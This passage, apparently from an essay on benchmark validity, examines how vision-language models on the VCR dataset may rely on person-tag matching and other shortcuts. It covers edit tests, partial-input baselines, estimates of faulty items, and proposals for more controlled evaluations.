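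The same process and image editor produced both the training and test pairs, so the model might have learned to notice traces of editing and look for the answer there, much as B2T2 apparently learned from the positions of masks. Sun and colleagues ran a control that makes this less likely. When they asked about parts of the picture that the edit hadn't touched, the trained model got both answers right in 73.60% of pairs, up from 59.86% before training. On seven outside benchmarks, training on pairs gave an average of 80.97%, about one point higher than the 79.81% from training on original pictures only.

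*Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a method whose tests differ more from its training. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor those that earn a higher reward. A correct answer earns more if it depended on the relevant part of the picture. A program replaces that region's visual features with an average of the features around it and measures how much the answer's log-probability falls, then repeats this for three other regions of similar size. The reward is highest when replacing the relevant region lowers the log-probability most.

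The tests were nine public benchmarks with no hidden regions. FREAK, the closest of these to an edit test, uses pictures that contradict expectations, such as one of eyeglasses with only one arm. Qwen3.5-9B scored 9.95% on FREAK before training, 18.73% after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 23.12% with the evidence reward. Rewarding only correct answers produced two thirds of the total gain. Qwen3-VL-8B improved less, from 28.85% to 31.18%.

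The method also had a side effect on questions that don't need a picture. In one example, the image was blank and the model had to choose the mass of a cement truck from 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. The model without this training chose the right answer from general knowledge, while the trained one replied "Cannot determine from image".

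## What a change in accuracy does and does not show about reasoning

When Ye and Kovashka edited the answers to questions about one person, B2T2's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 63.3%. They took falls like this as a reason to doubt that the models reason. At least five things could cause such a fall:

| Explanation | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Lost cue | The model had gained points from a tag shared by the question and the correct option, and the match is gone. |
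| Reversed cue | The matching tags are now in the distractors and draw the model toward them. |
| Changed meaning | A distractor has become true, or the correct option has become false. |
| Ambiguity | The right answer is the same, but the reader has to work out who "he" is. |
| Distribution shift | The edited options look unlike the ones in training. |

The last three could lower the score of a model that never matched tags at all.

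### How many faulty items would explain the fall

The effect of changed meaning is easy to estimate. Let $f$ be the share of items that the edit spoiled, $a$ the model's accuracy on sound items and $s$ its accuracy on spoiled ones. Then

$$\text{fall} = f\,(a - s)$$

If B2T2 does no better than guessing on spoiled items, its accuracy on them, $s$, is 25%. To explain the whole fall of 6.6 points, the share of spoiled items, $f$, would have to be 6.6 / (69.9 − 25), or about 15%. If only 5% of the items were spoiled, they would explain about 2.2 points.

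The share of items that would have to be faulty depends on how they are faulty. If a distractor becomes exactly as true as the official answer, B2T2 might split its choices between the two and score about 35% on those items, so 19% of items would have to be faulty. If a distractor becomes the better answer, a good model will almost always lose the point, and 9% would be enough.

The other models allow a tighter estimate, because all four answered the same edited items. HGL's accuracy fell by 3.7 points. If all the models guess on faulty items, and nothing in the edit helped HGL, then at most about 8% of the items can be faulty. That many faulty items would lower B2T2's accuracy by about 3.7 points, leaving nearly three points of its fall to the other explanations. So faulty items probably can't explain all of B2T2's fall, but they could explain more than half of it.

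Ye and Kovashka assumed that the edits to distractors are harmless "in most cases," but they didn't measure what share of the items were faulty. Their assumption would still hold if 15% were.

Other researchers have measured the fault rate of their own edits. In *FaithformBench* (2026), a language model altered 12,784 steps of mathematical arguments to make them invalid, and a panel of models judged that 97.8% of the edits had worked. Leaving out the other 2.2% changed no main result by more than 0.01. In the sarcasm test by Mukhametsharip and colleagues, most annotators judged that the right answer was still right for 94% of the captions checked. Fault rates of 2.2% and 6% on Rule-Singular would lower B2T2's accuracy by about 1.0 and 2.7 points. But a rule that changes tags without regard to the picture may well have a higher fault rate than either. Checking 200 random items by hand would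 distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 15%.

The error analysis in *TAB-VCR* found faults already present in VCR, such as answer options that overlapped in meaning and questions about the future with several plausible answers. These faults lower accuracy both before and after an edit, so only faults that the edit adds contribute to the fall in accuracy.

Whether ambiguous pronouns cause the fall in accuracy is also fairly easy to check. If they do, the fall should be much larger when the picture shows several men who could be "he" than when it shows one.

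Distribution shift is harder to rule out. Ye and Kovashka argue that a method that merely exploited a shift would do worse on the original items, whereas their masked training improved accuracy on both the original and the edited items. But a generally better model will usually score higher on both, whether or not the edited items are unusual.

### An unchanged score is ambiguous too

A model that can't tell people apart will look perfectly robust to an answer-preserving edit that only swaps their tags.

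UNITER, VL-BERT and VILLA, whose accuracy hardly changed with random tags, come close to this. Li and colleagues give the example of swapping "[table]" for "[person]", so some sentences presumably became absurd as well as wrong.

Li and colleagues also looked at how much attention each tag paid to the region it pointed to. One of their measures was the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_j}$$

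Here $M$ is the number of tags, and $\text{rank}_j$ is the position of the correct region when all regions are sorted by how much attention they get from tag $j$. A perfect score is 1. The models scored far lower, and Li and colleagues call the link between tag and object "almost nonexistent". Random sorting is a better comparison than a perfect score, and with between five and 13 objects in a picture it would score between about 0.24 and 0.46. Low attention is also weak evidence that the link is missing, because information about a person can reach a tag through other words.

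Researchers can learn more by using both kinds of edit on the same item. The table shows what each combination of results would suggest about a model that got the original item right:

| | Switches to the new right answer after an answer-changing edit | Doesn't switch to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the right answer after an answer-preserving edit** | The model seems to track who the question is about. It may still use a cue that neither edit touched. | The model probably ignores the tag, can't link it to a person, or prefers the old answer's wording. |
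| **Loses the right answer after an answer-preserving edit** | The model responds to the tag but may be matching text. A faulty or unfamiliar edit could also explain the loss. | The model is unreliable on this item, and the two edits can't show why. |

No one can yet place a VCR model in this table, because Kim and colleagues tested none of the models that Ye and Kovashka did. Even results for the same model wouldn't be enough if they came from different items, because a model that passes 80% of items under one kind of edit and 50% under the other could pass both on anywhere from 30% to 50% of items.

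The top right cell covers two different faults, because a model may fail to use a link to a person or may never have received a usable one. Kim and colleagues have some evidence on this from a version of VILLA they trained on pictures with a colored box around each person mentioned. On VCR-CS, this version got both questions right in 22.4% of pairs, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary version, a difference of about three pairs. It still repeated its answer in more than half of the pairs, so supplying the link evidently wasn't enough to make the model use it.

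### Cues that a partial-input baseline can't find

A text-only baseline is one kind of partial-input baseline, a model that gets only part of each item. If it scores well, that part contains cues to the answer, but Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can still contain such cues when the baseline fails.

They used SNLI, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). They then added a code letter to each sentence. The two letters together give away the label:

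| Letter in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every letter appears equally often with all three labels, so a model given only the letter from one sentence could do no better than guessing. Given only the letters from both sentences, it could score 100% without understanding either sentence.

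Feng and colleagues also found a cue of this kind in the real dataset. A BERT model scored 88.28% with the premise and hypothesis, and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%, a gain of 4.5 points, equal to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun is "camera". The model correctly chose "contradiction", apparently because training examples with similar hypotheses described children smiling at cameras. People usually smile at cameras, so the word is weak evidence that the boy isn't crying, although Feng and colleagues regard it as useless to a person. It can therefore be hard to distinguish a shortcut from the use of ordinary knowledge.

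A shared person tag in VCR works much like the code letters. Neither the tag in the question nor the tag in an option reveals the answer on its own, but a match between them might. This is one reason BERT's score of 27.6% from the options alone didn't prove that Adversarial Matching had worked.

A text-only baseline also can't show how often a model can succeed just by matching the text to the picture. Ye and Kovashka note that some distractors mention things unrelated to the image. A model could reject "[2] is getting into a carriage" just because the detector's list of objects contains no carriage. That takes some use of the picture but very little reasoning.

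### A model can ignore a shortcut it has learned

A high partial-input score also does not by itself show that a model trained on the full input ignores the rest of it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model trained on data with shortcuts still uses the rest of the input. They compare the model to a student who learns from exercises that give away the answers. A student who sees only part of each exercise can only cheat, but one who sees the whole exercise may still learn to solve it properly.

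Their RoBERTa model scored 91% on SNLI with the premise and hypothesis and 70% with the hypothesis alone. For the main test, they chose examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model got right. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise to change the label. For example, a girl walking an ox in a green field became a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true instead of false. One of them wrote the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78.

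These are the results for RoBERTa with both sentences, with 50 examples for each change:

| Original label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | neutral | 76% |
| entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| neutral | entailment | 42% |
| neutral | contradiction | 78% |
| contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| contradiction | neutral | 78% |

The average accuracy is 73%. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would have repeated its old answer and got most of these examples wrong. The word-counting model scored 16%, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the edits made its cues misleading.

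Accuracy was 42% on examples changed from neutral to entailment, although Srikanth and Rudinger say it was consistently above 70%. The average is also 18 points below RoBERTa's usual score, so the old cues may still have misled the model at times. But the model clearly used the premise. On a related task, judging whether a new sentence makes a claim more or less likely, it got about 75% of 300 edited examples right.

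The same may be true of models trained on VCR, however well a text-only model scores. To test this, researchers could choose questions that a text-only model answers correctly, edit the picture so that a different option becomes right, and see whether a model given the picture switches to that option. No one seems to have done this with VCR. The pairs built by Kim and colleagues change the question instead, and models did much worse on them than RoBERTa did here, so the encouraging result from SNLI may not extend to pictures.

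Srikanth and Rudinger say that real inference requires using the full input, but they don't try to say what would be sufficient for it.

### Is a matching tag really a shortcut?

Ye and Kovashka count any matching of references between the question and the answer as a shortcut. But a good answer to a question about [person2] will normally mention [person2], so some of this matching is part of understanding the question.

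A model can sensibly use a person tag to work out whom an option is about. It can also use the tag as a shortcut, preferring "[2] is going into the store" to "He is going into the store" when both mean the same man.

Ye and Kovashka's rule removes the repetition from the correct option, but it also removes a good reason to reject some distractors. When R2C switched its answer from the store to the bathroom, it may have lost legitimate evidence rather than a shortcut. Running each half of the rule separately would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from removing the repetition.

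Repeated words do give away the answer in some cases. Kim and colleagues show a question that asks why a light is on in the warehouse near [PERSON1]. The official answer is that criminals are hiding in the warehouse and [PERSON1] is going to confront them. VILLA chose it, while PINT, the version trained to link tags to people, chose "It is dark outside," which is also a reasonable explanation. The official answer stands out mainly because it repeats "warehouse" and [PERSON1], which suggests that it was written about this scene. A model that relies on the repetition has learned how the VCR dataset was built, which would not help it work out why a real light is on.

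### What "genuine reasoning" would have to mean

Ye and Kovashka define reasoning as "a generalizable process that analyzes the structure of the world", and add that it should ideally survive small changes to the wording. Because this definition includes robustness, a model that fails their test falls short of reasoning by their standard, even if it understood the picture and failed only because a sentence was worded oddly.

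*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, explains that a test has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures what its designers intend. Its scores should agree with those of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and shouldn't track unrelated abilities (discriminant validity).

Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, applied these ideas to coreference, the relation between two expressions that refer to the same thing. This is very close to VCR, where a model has to link "he" to [person2]. Coreference also seems much easier to define than reasoning, yet its tests have trouble with all of these requirements:

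- Datasets disagree about what counts. Some link general nouns such as "trees" to later mentions and others don't, so a model can lose points for following the definition it learned.
- Tests rank systems differently. Maverick, a system built for coreference, scored 90% on pronouns in ordinary text from the OntoGUM dataset, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 84%. On puzzles like the one about Paul and George, Llama led by 82% to 71%.
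- Some apparent progress came from elsewhere. When Porada gave old and new coreference systems the same underlying language model, a five-year-old design trailed the newest by less than one point.

All three problems could affect VCR. Ye and Kovashka count robustness to wording as part of "reasoning", while Kim and colleagues focus on whether models can tell people apart. No one knows whether the two tests would rank models the same way. Scores on both may also depend partly on whether a model can read the person tags.

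*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) discusses two possible explanations for why language models that did well on established reasoning benchmarks struggled with tasks in invented languages. Either the new tasks measure something other than reasoning, or success on the old benchmarks never required it. The paper favors the second, on the view that reasoning requires handling meaning abstractly. Someone who defines reasoning differently could choose the first.

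*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes to settle such questions with a theory that predicts which measurements should correlate. For VCR, the theory could start from a narrower ability than "reasoning", such as basing answers on what the picture shows about a person rather than on how the text refers to them. If a model has this ability, replacing a person's tag with a clear pronoun should not change its answer, but asking about another person should change it whenever the facts differ. Models that do well on both tests should also be good at simple questions about who is wearing what. If these results did not correlate across many models, the tests would not be measuring one ability.

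### Smaller questions about the same picture

In *Understanding ME?*, Wang, You and colleagues (2022) instead left the VCR item unchanged and asked models simpler follow-up questions about the same scene. They reasoned that a model that understands the scene should be able to answer these too.

A program generated the questions from a caption of the film still, the VCR question and answer rewritten as a statement, and related facts from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. From each source it extracted a simple statement, such as "boy, in front of, people", and turned it into a question, such as "What is the boy in front of?" It made distractors by replacing part of the statement and kept the three that an image-matching model scored as most relevant to the picture. This produced about 630,000 four-option questions. In a sample of 100 that workers had checked and corrected, the majority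 answer of five new workers was right 99% of the time, and single workers were right 89%.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on ordinary VCR:

| Model | VCR Q→A | From the caption | From the question and answer | From general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-BERT | 75.5 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 55.8 |
| UNITER | 76.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| VILLA | 78.3 | 58.4 | 61.1 | 56.6 |

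The models did about 20 points worse on questions that were meant to be easier. The VCR items were unedited, so a spoiled distractor or a reversed cue can't be the reason for the gap.

The gap between VL-BERT and humans on caption questions could be partly due to unfamiliar wording, since the program's short, formulaic sentences look little like VCR's. Training VL-BERT on caption and text questions as well raised its accuracy on caption questions to 60.1%, still far below the human score. So the style of the questions explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

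A wrong answer to a follow-up question also doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut to answer the main question. Someone can correctly say that a man is playing a solo without noticing who is standing behind him. The test is most convincing when the main question can't be answered without knowing the answer to the follow-up.

Wang and colleagues tried to connect performance on the VCR question and a follow-up question by reporting how often a model got both right. All nine figures match the product of the two separate accuracies to within about 0.01 points, so they add nothing to those accuracies. (For VL-BERT, the match requires the VCR accuracy of 75.67% that the paper gives elsewhere.) Real counts would hardly ever agree that closely, so Wang and colleagues probably multiplied the percentages. If each VCR item had one caption question, the separate accuracies imply that VILLA answered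 the main question correctly and the caption question wrongly in at least 20% of items.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A better test would make several versions of every item and give them all to the same model. Take "Where is [2] going?", and suppose that [2] is on his way to the store while another man, [1], is on his way to the bathroom:

| Version | What changes | What it helps to rule out |
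|---|---|---|
| Pronoun edit | Every "[2]" in the options becomes "he" or "him". The other tags stay. | A reversed cue, because no option now shares a tag with the question |
| Control edit | The same number of other words change, such as "going" to "heading". All tags stay. | Sensitivity to any rewording |
| Person edit | All the options say "he". The question asks about [2], then about [1]. | Ignoring the tag, and matching tags between question and options |
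| No picture | The model gets each version without the image. | Wording that gives away the answer |

The effect of the shared tag is the drop in accuracy after the pronoun edit minus the drop after the control edit. If accuracy drops from 70% to 64% with pronouns and from 70% to 67% with the control, three of the six points are due to the tag. The control has to be as natural as the pronoun edit, or it will hide part of the effect.

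People should also be tested on every version. If their accuracy drops by two points on the pronoun edit, ambiguity or changed meaning could explain about two points of the model's drop too. If most people no longer choose the intended answer to an item, the item is faulty, and researchers should report the results with and without it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) does some of this checking in advance, including a reworded question only if it passes a validity check and keeps its original answer. It also includes questions that have no answer. In VCR, such a question could ask where a man is going when the picture doesn't show it.

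Confidence intervals show which differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Suppose a model answers 15% of items correctly after only one of the two edits, either the pronoun edit or the control edit. With 159 items, the size of VCR-CS, the difference in accuracy between the edits would have a margin of error of about six points, too large to detect a three-point effect. With 2,000 items, the margin would be about 1.7 points. If many items come from the same film, a paired bootstrap should resample whole films, because a model's mistakes about the same cast and setting are likely to be correlated.
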